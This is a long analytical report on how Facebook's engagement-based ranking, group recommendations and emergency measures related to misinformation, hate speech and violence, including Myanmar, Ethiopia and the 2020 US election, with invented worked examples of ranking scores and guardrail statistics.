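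Staff later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Ordinary MSI covers what the viewer might do with the post.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the software predicts that a viewer's own reactions to a post will be worth 0.3 points. It also predicts a 2% chance that the viewer will reshare the post, which would lead to 40 points of activity by other people. This possible downstream activity adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, raising the post's score from 0.3 to 1.1. Most of the score comes from what other people might do, and the viewer may not care for the post at all.

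In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. These tests are better evidence than the memos on reshares because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the result.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then took several proposals to Zuckerberg. One would have extended the removal of the boost to other kinds of content and to more countries than the few, such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, where changes were already under way. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

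Zuckerberg was in effect using MSI as a guardrail, but it was badly suited to this decision. Facebook had added the downstream boost to produce comments and reshares, which MSI counts, so removing the boost would tend to lower MSI even if every lost reshare had been of a false story. Resharing a false story with an angry sentence earned as many points as a friend's thoughtful reply. A fairer test would have compared the amount of false content removed with the loss of interactions that people said they valued. The memo is Stepanov's summary of a conversation, and Hagey and Horwitz do not report how large a loss counted as material.

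The limit to civic and health posts left gaps because software first had to identify those posts. Facebook staff explained in an undated internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. If a classifier recognised only 40% of the political posts in a language, the other 60% would keep their boost.

Staff planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users divided among three treatments and 1% in a control group. The first treatment would slow posts moving quickly along a chain of reshares, the second would demote posts at least two reshares away from the original, and the third would remove the downstream boost for shares from all content. None of the treatments required software to judge what a post was about, which staff thought made them easier to defend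 and more effective where classifiers were weak.

They also planned to measure the effect on what they called essential content, as well as on MSI and sessions. Reshares also spread useful posts. In the academic experiment that removed reshares from participants' feeds later in 2020, participants saw less untrustworthy content but also knew less about the news.

### The angry reaction

All emoji reactions started with a weight of 5 in 2018. By December 2019, an angry face counted four times as much as a like. In early 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of every reaction but kept them equal, because some staff were reluctant to judge one emotion against another. The angry reaction's weight was 1.5 points before the final cut, according to Metz, and zero by 1 October 2020, according to Stars and Stripes.

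The case for the cut in reaction weights rested largely on which posts drew which reactions. Platformer recounts that by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In July 2020 staff reported that laughing reactions were also very common on such posts. The more laughing reactions a political post had, the less viewers trusted it or thought it good for their community. Under the new weights, a loving or caring reaction counted 2 points and a laughing, surprised or sad one counted 1.

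Facebook also tried another way to reduce the influence of anger. According to a launch note published by Cameron and colleagues, an internal test used "p(anger)", presumably the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to limit how much angry reactions affected ranking and demotions. Another document describes using a survey about individual comments to check changes to MSI. The survey addressed a weakness in the original design, which counted the words in a comment regardless of whether anyone welcomed it.

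Facebook staff were deciding between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction. They asked the communications department which would be easier to defend outside the company, and chose 0. Such a small difference would have had little effect on the feed, so choosing on public relations grounds may have been harmless. But the consultation suggests that staff expected to have to explain the weight someday.

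Reducing the weight of angry reactions changed scores less than its symbolic importance suggests. At 1.5 points per angry reaction, the attack on the politician in the example scores 520 instead of 590. At zero it scores 490, still nearly twice as much as the holiday photo. A long, furious comment on the post is still worth 30 points, so 15 of them are worth 450.

Changing which comments counted could do more. In autumn 2020 Facebook planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. Cameron and colleagues also list a note about filtering bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting out of the metric. If such a filter excluded 8 of the 15 comments on the attack, the attack's score would fall to 250, just below the photo's 260. But the filter would need software that can distinguish bullying from a heated argument, and building that is much harder than changing the weight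 of an emoji.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook made its fullest case in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to staff. The company argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed. It said that if Facebook were the chief cause, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, yet it had fallen in several countries with high social media use. It added that polarising posts and misinformation also circulate on messaging apps without ranking, such as WhatsApp and iMessage. Facebook also said that internal and external research had shown meaningful contact with friends and family to be better for people's wellbeing, that it had kept refining the measure, and that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of views.

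A Facebook spokesperson told FOX Business that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Zuckerberg rejected the idea that Facebook pushed anger for profit, saying that advertisers don't want their advertisements next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find such problems and reduce them as efficiently as possible.

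Facebook has a strong argument that the 2018 change did not cause polarisation as a whole. The trend began in the twentieth century, and researchers who experimentally replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election found no detectable effect on polarisation. Critics who blamed the change for the state of American politics went well beyond the evidence.

Facebook's own data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the formula spread more divisive material and gave publishers and political parties a reason to post it. That can be true even if national polarisation would have risen anyway. False stories can spread on messaging apps without ranking, but ranking could still affect how far they spread. The hate speech figure covers only posts that break the rules, so it excludes most political attacks and many misleading stories. Facebook conceded part of the point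 in its memo, writing that the change made people more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reports that Frances Haugen's lawyers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. They alleged that Facebook had misled investors and the public by saying it prioritised meaningful interactions, and cited internal studies showing that the ranking promoted divisive and low-quality posts. Whether Facebook deceived anyone depends on what its executives knew when it made each statement. Zuckerberg's January 2018 announcement came before the surveys and memos that critics rely on, but later statements about meaningful social interactions did not.

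### What a test before launch could have found

Facebook already had the data to discover some of these problems in 2017. Emoji reactions had existed since February 2016, so staff could have checked which posts attracted angry reactions before giving each emoji reaction five points. They could also have examined what people reshared, and whether posts with hostile comments got more clicks. Comparing the old and new rankings offline would have identified the posts that stood to gain most from the new points, and reviewers could have read a few thousand of them within days.

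Facebook could have learned more from its A/B tests. A survey of participants might well have shown the drop in feed quality that users reported that summer, although some of that drop may have come later, as publishers adapted. The loss of Android users in India appeared within about three months of launch, so a large enough test there, with results broken down by device, had a reasonable chance of detecting it. Zuckerman pointed out that people in some countries use Facebook more for news than to keep up with friends, which was a reason to expect from the start that results would differ by country.

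No test on a small share of users could have measured how parties and publishers would respond. Facebook could have released the change in one country first and watched what its politicians posted, since a Polish party's audience, for example, is mostly in Poland. But such a trial would have taken many months, and staff had little more than a month to design the measure. The trial could also have misled them. Poland's Civic Platform party became more negative after losing elections in 2015, and researchers running a trial there that year might have blamed the ranking change.

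Facebook's researchers learned about the parties' tactics in 2019 by talking to them. Staff could still have shown a draft of the points to a few publishers and campaign teams in 2017 and asked for their reactions. People whose jobs depend on reach would probably have seen quickly which posts would benefit from making a comment worth 30 points. Facebook could also have begun tracking the tone of public pages on the day of the launch, instead of waiting for BuzzFeed to complain.

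### The measure since 2018

In early 2019, Facebook's ranking team concluded that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", and that improving the ranking of public content would work better. The company kept the measure anyway and revised it several times in 2020. In April 2020 it was still treating losses of MSI as a reason to reject safety changes.

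In August 2021 Facebook announced it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The change resembled the proposal Zuckerberg had declined to adopt broadly almost a year and a half earlier. Facebook made it partly in response to user surveys and criticism of how protesters had used the platform before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

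That autumn, Facebook said it continually updated the MSI formula. Meta does not publish its current weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2018 scale is still in use. Other platforms still favour comments over likes, though less steeply. The code X released in August 2026 gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, compared with thirty times for a significant comment on Facebook in 2018.

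## Hate speech, extremist groups and countries with weak review

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, wrote in a presentation that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", she said, and most of those joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman, who made the presentation public in 2020, report that other employees said the problem wasn't unique to Germany or to groups.

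### How group suggestions work

Facebook has not published the formula it used to suggest groups in 2016. Such software usually collects groups that the user's friends belong to, or that resemble the user's existing groups, and ranks them by the predicted chance that the user will join. It can do this without any information about what a group discusses. Suppose 5% of the members of a group opposing a refugee shelter also belong to a group that spreads conspiracy theories about refugees, compared with 0.1% of all users. Members of the first group are then 50 times as likely as the average user to belong to the second, so the software suggests it to the rest of them. Each person who joins increases the overlap, which makes further suggestions more likely.

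Facebook had good commercial reasons to count each join as a success, since active groups encourage members to come back. Three years after Lee's presentation, Fidji Simo, the head of the Facebook app, was still saying "Everywhere there are friends, there should be Groups" (Amnesty International, *The Social Atrocity*, 2022). An A/B test of a better suggestion model would have recorded the extra joins as a benefit. A guardrail on user reports would probably have missed the harm, because most of the German groups were private or secret. Few outsiders could see the posts, and members who enjoyed them had no reason to report them.

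The 64% figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through a recommendation, not the share of recommended groups that were extremist. Some of the people who joined this way would have found the group through a search or a friend anyway. Horwitz and Seetharaman give no figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, the software was enlarging all groups alike. In that case, excluding extremist groups from recommendations would help more than adjusting the formula.

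Facebook declined to tell Horwitz and Seetharaman how it had dealt with Lee's findings. A spokeswoman said the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had built "a robust integrity team". The company made larger changes later. Meta told US senators that it temporarily stopped recommending civic and political groups in the United States in 2020, and in early 2021 decided to keep the policy and extend it worldwide. It also introduced a waiting period before its software can recommend a new group, so that it can first monitor the quality of its posts, and limited how many invitations one person can send a day.

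The rule on civic groups avoids the need to decide which political groups are extremist. But software still has to recognise which groups are civic, and Facebook's software did this poorly in many high-risk countries. A waiting period achieves little if neither the software nor the staff can read the posts. Some dangerous groups wouldn't look political. In Myanmar, activists worried most about groups and pages named after people's home towns, where users spread rumours of imminent attacks by Muslims.

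### Two accounts that received the suggestions

Facebook researchers also studied recommendations by creating accounts for imaginary people. In February 2019, a researcher started one in India and spent three weeks following recommendations to join groups, watch videos and explore pages. The feed filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence, and the researcher wrote of having seen more images of dead people in those weeks than in a lifetime. The New York Times described the test in October 2021, using leaked documents.

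That summer another researcher created an account for a fictional user, Carol Smith, a conservative mother in North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. NBC News reported that within two days Facebook was suggesting groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in the American elite. Carol did not join them, but within a week her feed was full of groups and pages that had broken Facebook's rules. Facebook replied that the study covered one hypothetical user and had helped inform its decision to remove QAnon.

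Carol's account is more informative than the Indian one, because few real people accept every suggestion as the Indian account did. The Indian test also coincided with a suicide bombing that killed about 40 Indian security personnel in Kashmir, so the feed may have been unusually violent. Neither test had a comparison account, and two accounts can't show how many real users had similar feeds. Still, the method is inexpensive and needs no classifier, only someone who can read the language. A company could run a few dozen such accounts in each country with the old ranking and the new one, and compare their feeds.

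### Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges examined a network of 43 Facebook pages that the army ran or had links to, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026). The operators published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech on 36 of these pages in the second half of 2017.

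The evidence that Facebook failed to remove such posts is strong. The company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar in mid-2014. According to one investigation, it had five in April 2018, for 18 million users. The company told US legislators that June that it had added dozens over two years, but it has never disclosed how many it had during the atrocities. A UN fact-finding mission reported one post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor, users shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters called for the person's death. Facebook answered each time that the post did not break its rules. It removed the post several weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact inside the company.

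None of this establishes what effect the ranking had. The UN mission concluded that social media's role was "significant", but one of its members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms functioned. The human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned, published in November 2018, did not examine them either. Both documents are evidence about posts, moderators and warnings, although people often cite them as proof that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the violence.

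Amnesty tried to fill the gap with interviews and leaked documents. After riots in 2014, activists and Facebook released a set of stickers that users could attach to hateful posts as a plea for peace. Activists came to believe that the software counted each sticker as engagement and showed the posts to more people. That fits how engagement ranking works, though they were judging from outside the company. A 2018 study by Victoire Rio, who worked on digital rights in Myanmar, found that networks tied to the army and to Buddhist nationalists regularly used clickbait headlines and requests for shares, evidently because they thought engagement would get their posts shown to more people.

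The most direct evidence is from 2020, when a Facebook team investigated a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom the company had banned two years earlier. The team found that over 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. Chaining accounted for about half the time people in Myanmar spent on video. Facebook's software therefore seems to have promoted Wirathu's video more than the average one, although the first figure is a share of views and the second is a share of time.

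Amnesty concluded that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement and that the company substantially contributed to the harm. The first claim is probably right, since Facebook was already ranking by predicted engagement in 2017 and hateful posts drew a lot of engagement. But Amnesty did not measure how much less hate people would have seen with another ranking. The army commander-in-chief's page had about 2.9 million followers, who could also have seen its posts in a chronological feed. The change to meaningful social interactions, the focus of many of the leaked documents, came in 2018, after the worst of the violence.

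Meta's responses have mostly been about moderation. In 2018 it conceded that "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence offline. In 2022 it told Amnesty that its investments in Myanmar since 2017 had been significant, but that it could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits. It did not answer Amnesty's question about when it had first learned of the risks of its ranking.

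### Ethiopia

The case against Meta over the 2020–2022 war in northern Ethiopia centres on two men. In October 2021, Facebook users began accusing Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links to the rebel side. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty, says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia after similar accusations against him spread. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes both men's cases.

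Amnesty documented the posts about both men in a 2023 report and blamed both Facebook's ranking and slow removal, as it had in Myanmar. Amnesty employed Tekle, so it was not fully neutral, but that doesn't affect the record of the posts. The three weeks between the first post and the murder suggest that moderation failed. Showing that ranking mattered would require Meta's records of how many people saw the posts because they followed the page, how many because a friend reshared them, and how many because Facebook placed them high in the feed or recommended them.

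Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its meaningful-interactions figures. If she is right, the engagement goal also weakened moderation, and ranking and removal are not entirely separate issues. But soft actions presumably include demotion, which also reduces interactions, so the motive is less clear than she suggests. Facebook had also begun to give predicted reshares less weight in its ranking in Ethiopia before the war. Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners, but some of its partners in Ethiopia said the company was complacent when they reported posts.

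### What the courts have decided

No court has yet decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to violence in either country. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, so it made no finding about the company. It treated the army's use of Facebook as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent, but voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that the posts themselves were direct and public incitement to genocide.

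Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the United States for at least $150 billion. They alleged that Facebook's ranking promoted hateful posts because people engaged with them, and that the resulting likes and comments encouraged users to write more of them. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, under Section 230, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. The judges held that, under the court's precedents, matching users with posts is part of publishing, so they did not need to decide whether the allegations were true.

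All three judges nevertheless wrote or joined opinions arguing that earlier rulings had stretched Section 230 too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In November a panel of the same court still applied the old precedent to Instagram's recommendations in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a sex-trafficking case.

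The Rohingya plaintiffs had also complained that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface. They barely argued this point on appeal, and the court held that they had forfeited it. A 2025 ruling against Twitter suggests, however, that some claims about reporting tools can survive Section 230.

The Ethiopian case has got further. Meareg's son Abrham filed it in Nairobi in December 2022 with Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company not registered there and that its terms of service send disputes to American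 courts. The High Court rejected these arguments in April 2025 because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. It scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposes.

### How a global guardrail misses a country

Classifiers can be useful in launch review even when they are poor at finding individual posts. In a document from about July 2019, a Facebook employee estimated that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, but added that imprecise metrics still gave "a decent sense of whether a launch is increasing hate speech". If a classifier recognises only 30% of hateful posts in both the treatment and control groups, a 10% rise in hate speech still appears as a 10% rise in detected posts. But if a language has no classifier, the detected amount is zero in both groups,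 even if the change increases hate speech.

The employee's figure of 2% for the share of hate speech Facebook acts on is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement to the Senate in October 2020 that Facebook proactively identified about 94% of the hate speech it removed. Of a million hateful posts, Facebook might act on 20,000, of which its own systems find 18,800. The 94% figure can therefore rise without any fall in the far larger number of hateful posts that stay up. It excludes hate speech that neither software nor users flagged, which may be nearly all the hate speech in some languages.

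An invented example shows what this does to a guardrail on prevalence. Country A has a classifier, which for simplicity makes no mistakes, and country B has none. A ranking change reduces hate speech in A by a fifth and doubles it in B:

| | Daily views | Hateful views before | Hateful views after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9 billion | 9 million (0.10%) | 7.2 million (0.08%) |
| Country B | 1 billion | 5 million (0.50%) | 10 million (1.00%) |
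| Total the company measures | 10 billion | 9 million (0.09%) | 7.2 million (0.072%) |
| True total | 10 billion | 14 million (0.14%) | 17.2 million (0.172%) |

The company sees a 20% improvement, although hate speech has risen by 23%. Demotions widen the difference between the countries. If the ranking demotes posts that a classifier flags as hateful, those posts lose reach in country A but keep their full score in country B.

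The company needs a separate limit for B as well as a classifier, because the worldwide average can improve while hate speech in B increases. If B had 200 million daily views instead of 1 billion, the doubling would add 1 million hateful views while A lost 1.8 million, and the average would improve even with perfect measurement.

It could enforce such a limit without a classifier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, reviewers would need to label fewer than 5,000 views in each group, or about 28,000 if each user contributes 100 views and those views are as closely related as in the earlier example. Five people who each label 1,000 posts a day could label the larger number for both groups in about eleven working days. The five Burmese speakers Facebook reportedly had in April 2018 could have done this for one major ranking change, though they would have had to neglect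 their other work. Detecting smaller increases would take far more labels. A lack of classifiers explains why Facebook could not check every change in every country, but it did not prevent Facebook from checking the largest changes in the most dangerous countries.

Gaps in language coverage persisted for years. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Facebook had trained its systems on five of India's 22 official languages. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from the UN mission's reports, and Facebook approved all eight. But language can't explain Carol's recommendations, because Facebook's software worked best in English. In her case and that of the German groups, the harm went unnoticed because the team measured success by how often people joined, and nobody had set a limit on what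 they joined.

### Assessment after entry and review before launch

The human rights assessment for Myanmar appeared seven years after Facebook entered the country and more than a year after the army's main attacks. Such assessments examine a company's overall effect on a country. Assessors can interview activists and victims and consider dangers that no A/B test measures, such as an army that runs popular pages or a population that gets most of its news from one app. But they usually make recommendations about a service that is already running, and their report doesn't stop the next ranking change.

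A launch review, by contrast, concerns one change and uses recent evidence, and someone may have the power to refuse the change. But reviewers in California are unlikely to know that a rumour about a local landmark could start a riot in Myanmar, and they won't learn it from an average across all users.

The two would work better together if the assessment came first. Facebook had plenty of information for an early assessment. In July 2014, a false accusation of rape against two Muslim men spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay, Myanmar, and the authorities then temporarily blocked the site. Activists repeatedly warned the company between 2012 and 2017, including on visits to its headquarters. Nearly a year before the war in Ethiopia, David Kaye, a UN expert on free expression, called on social media companies to build regular contact with local groups there and give them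 a fast way to report dangerous posts.

Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar around 2016, let publishers earn advertising money from clicks and views on articles that opened inside Facebook. According to Rio's research, legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait and fake news sites had replaced them. The programme may not be the only cause. But a country assessment could have warned that clickbait about Muslims was both popular and dangerous, and a trial in Myanmar could have tracked which publishers gained, using only a list of the top ten websites and someone who could read them.

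## Changes released without full review or against warnings

In Myanmar, Facebook lacked the staff and software to measure the harm its feed might do. In other cases a company could have measured the harm, or had heard a warning, and went ahead anyway. The evidence for these cases ranges from internal documents with exact dates to one unnamed engineer's account. Documents are usually good evidence of what staff measured and when they changed a setting, but weaker evidence of motives, because outsiders often learn the reasons for a decision from people who argued against it.

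### Competition with TikTok

Instagram launched Reels, its feed of short videos, in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In March 2026 the BBC's Marianna Spring and Mike Radford published accounts from more than a dozen insiders at Meta, TikTok and elsewhere in the industry. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta who ran experiments on how the company ranked posts, told the BBC that Meta had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards, and gave it dozens of internal research documents.

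According to one of these documents, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7%. The BBC does not give the underlying rates. If 0.2% of comments on the main feed were bullying or harassment, for instance, the rate on Reels would be 0.35%.

The comparison is good evidence that Reels had a problem after launch, but it doesn't establish that anyone skipped a review. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because Reels showed videos to many people who didn't know the creator, and strangers may be ruder than friends. That would hardly excuse the launch, since Reels was meant to reach strangers and staff could have made the same comparison in any limited trial. Motyl may not have seen the launch himself, since the BBC writes in one place that he was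 a senior researcher from 2021 and in another that his job ran from 2019 to 2023.

Motyl also said that safety staff needed the agreement of the teams that ran Reels to add a protective feature to it, and that those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic material drew more engagement. If he is right, the people responsible for growth were reviewing safety changes, which is roughly the reverse of a launch review's purpose. A former senior employee told the BBC that Meta put 700 staff on expanding Reels while it refused safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool CrowdTangle Facebook had bought, also remembered the figure of 700.

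The most serious claim has the least support. An engineer whom the BBC calls Tim said his team had been reducing borderline content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, until management told it to allow more. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believed, reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg. The BBC published no document recording the instruction and no figures for how much more borderline content users then saw.

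Meta replied, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." But Tim described a decision to stop holding harmful posts back, not a decision to promote them. A ranking that rewards engagement would then spread some of those posts further without anyone intending it.

Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation software from 2020 to 2024, described a similar problem that arose without orders from management. TikTok tried to improve its algorithm almost every week to gain market share, and Ding began to notice more borderline posts. Engineers paid little attention to what was in a post. "To us, all the content is just an ID," he said. They relied on safety teams to remove anything harmful.

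That division of labour can miss posts that break no rule. Ding said the problem posts appeared only after someone had been browsing for a while, so a reviewer who checked the first twenty videos of a session would have missed them. This is one engineer's impression, not a measurement. TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated" and said it invests in technology that stops people from ever seeing harmful content.

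### The boost for Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023 Elon Musk's Twitter post about the Super Bowl got about 9.1 million impressions, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on unnamed insiders and internal documents, Musk's cousin James Musk asked engineers at 2:36 on Monday morning for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it after Musk's deputies warned that all the engineers would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

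Twitter released the fix that afternoon. It exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed, and multiplied their scores by 1,000. A post by Musk that scored 0.001, which the viewer almost certainly would not care about, would rise to 1.0 and go first, ahead of post B from the ranking example at the start, which scored 0.49. People who opened the app that Monday found a dozen or more of his posts and replies, whether or not they followed him.

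Engineers had found some legitimate reasons to look into Elon Musk's reach. Many people had blocked or muted him, and by some internal estimates the software was showing his posts only about half as often as it should have. But fixing that fault did not require a multiplier of 1,000. Twitter soon lowered the multiplier but did not remove it.

The evidence for the boost is strong because millions of users could see the result, and Musk then promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. The evidence for the threats to engineers rests on the insiders' accounts. Platformer mentions no review of the change, and it was released less than a day after the request, which left too little time for a useful A/B test. Staff also had a reason not to object, because the week before, Musk had fired one of the company's two remaining principal engineers, who had told him that his view counts were falling partly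 because people had lost interest in him.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook's civic integrity team had prepared the 63 emergency measures that complicated the chronological feed experiment. Staff called them "break the glass" measures. The fullest account is a leaked staff draft from the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. The draft relies on documents Facebook gave the committee, so its dates are good evidence, but its conclusions are the staff's own, and the committee left many of their findings out of what it published.

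Several measures changed the ranking directly. Proportional demotion, for example, reduced a post's ranking score by the predicted chance that it broke a rule. If software gave a post a 30% chance of inciting violence, the post lost 30% of its score. Jackson (2024), who helped to write the draft, says in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that internal messages suggested this was highly effective. He adds that executives hesitated at first because demoting most of the harmful posts meant also demoting posts the software was unsure about. Of a hundred posts with a 30% chance of breaking a rule, about seventy would not break it.

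In the days after the vote, violence and incitement on Facebook rose by as much as 45% by some counts. The company added more measures, including one that demoted publishers with a low score for "news ecosystem quality" and boosted those with a high one. By early December the figures for incitement were back at their pre-election level, and Facebook set 8 December as the target date for withdrawing the measures. The draft gives dates for twelve of the 63, including these:

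| Measure | Began | Ended | After the attack on 6 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion for violence and incitement | 26 October | 3 December | Restored, then ended in late January |
| Demotion of posts with keywords for voter-fraud claims | 5 November | 30 November | Restored for two new claims, ended 30 January |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false stories | 5 November | 3 December | Restored 14 January, ended 29 January |
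| Demotion of low-quality news and boost for high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | Restored 13 January, ended 16 February |
| No recommendations for civic groups | 20 October | Kept | Kept |

According to the draft, Facebook withdrew at least 34. An earlier report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gave a figure of up to 22, from an internal spreadsheet. The draft also says these withdrawals came after 8 December, although its own list shows some ending more than a week earlier.

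Facebook's reason for withdrawing the measures was weak, because incitement had returned to normal while they were running and might not have stayed normal without them. The company could have tested this by withdrawing the measures for a random 10% of users and comparing them with the rest. It lowered some measures in steps, to 75%, 50%, 25% and then nothing, but the whole process took ten days, and the draft doesn't mention any such comparison.

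The measurements also excluded posts falsely claiming that the election had been stolen, which did not count as violations because Facebook had no rule against such claims. Staff tracked the posts with the widest reach for "situational awareness", and these had tens of millions of views.

Staff debated withdrawing each measure, but three ended early by mistake. Two restricted comments in groups with high rates of hateful or violent speech, and the third stopped groups from adopting names that challenged the election result. When an employee noticed on 8 December, the company decided not to restore them, reasoning that their absence was "not likely to be obvious" and that restoring them wasn't "worth the risk". Five days earlier, executives had discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections until the runoff elections in Georgia on 5 January. They thought the measures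 were for national events and that a state election did not qualify.

### Whether the withdrawal mattered

On 6 January 2021 a crowd that believed the election had been stolen broke into the Capitol, and Facebook began restoring measures the same day. Frances Haugen told *60 Minutes* that the company had switched them off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, responded to such criticism in October 2021 in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). He called it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one set of measures among many. He said the company had turned some of them off gradually as warning signs returned to earlier levels and had kept many in place until the inauguration, but he did not mention the three that staff switched off by mistake.

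The draft's own chronology partly supports Rosen. The Stop the Steal protest movement grew mainly through Facebook groups, much of it while the measures were in force. The first group gained more than 360,000 members in under a day before Facebook removed it on 5 November. By the end of the month there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. Facebook kept its ban on recommending civic groups throughout, so withdrawing other measures did not put these groups back among its suggestions. In November, then, the lack of a rule against false claims of a stolen election probably mattered more than the ranking.

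Withdrawing the demotions could still have helped false claims to spread in December. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, traced about a billion posts that US adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The spread and reach of misinformation fell sharply when Facebook was intervening most. Those periods surrounded an election and a riot, so Facebook's interventions may not explain the whole drop. The academics on the team asked Meta for more detail about the measures but did not get it.

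The news figures are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Bagchi and colleagues found the drop of about 24% in untrustworthy outlets' share of news views over a period from election day to 8 March 2021. The measure that favoured high-quality news was off for more than a month in the middle of that period and ended three weeks before the period did. Either other measures caused most of the drop, such as Facebook's demotion of political videos from low-quality news pages, which it never withdrew, or people's interest in those outlets fell for unrelated reasons.

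The motive for the withdrawal is also less clear than Haugen's account suggests. The committee's staff concluded that fear of angering Republican politicians explained more of Facebook's failures in this period than the pursuit of engagement did. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, investigators repeat that people who argued for bold action met political resistance more often than explicitly financial resistance. Neither finding rules out growth as a reason for particular decisions, and a document points to it as a reason for decisions about groups.

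In February 2021 Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups, including the daily limit on invitations. According to an internal assessment, lower limits had reduced confirmed invitations by 16% to 29%, people joining groups by 3% to 5%, and daily active groups by 1% to 2%, but had no significant effect on the "downstream metrics that we care most about". By its own account, Facebook therefore lost little from the lower limits, but it decided to use the daily limit only in emergencies.

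The evidence of benefit was much weaker, and the assessment called it "anecdotal". It noted that the limit had stopped 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group from sending more invitations on 4 November, and 250 the next day. The group had still grown enormously. Invitations were unusually concentrated, with 0.3% of members of Stop the Steal groups sending 30% of them, so a stricter limit might have done more while affecting few ordinary users.

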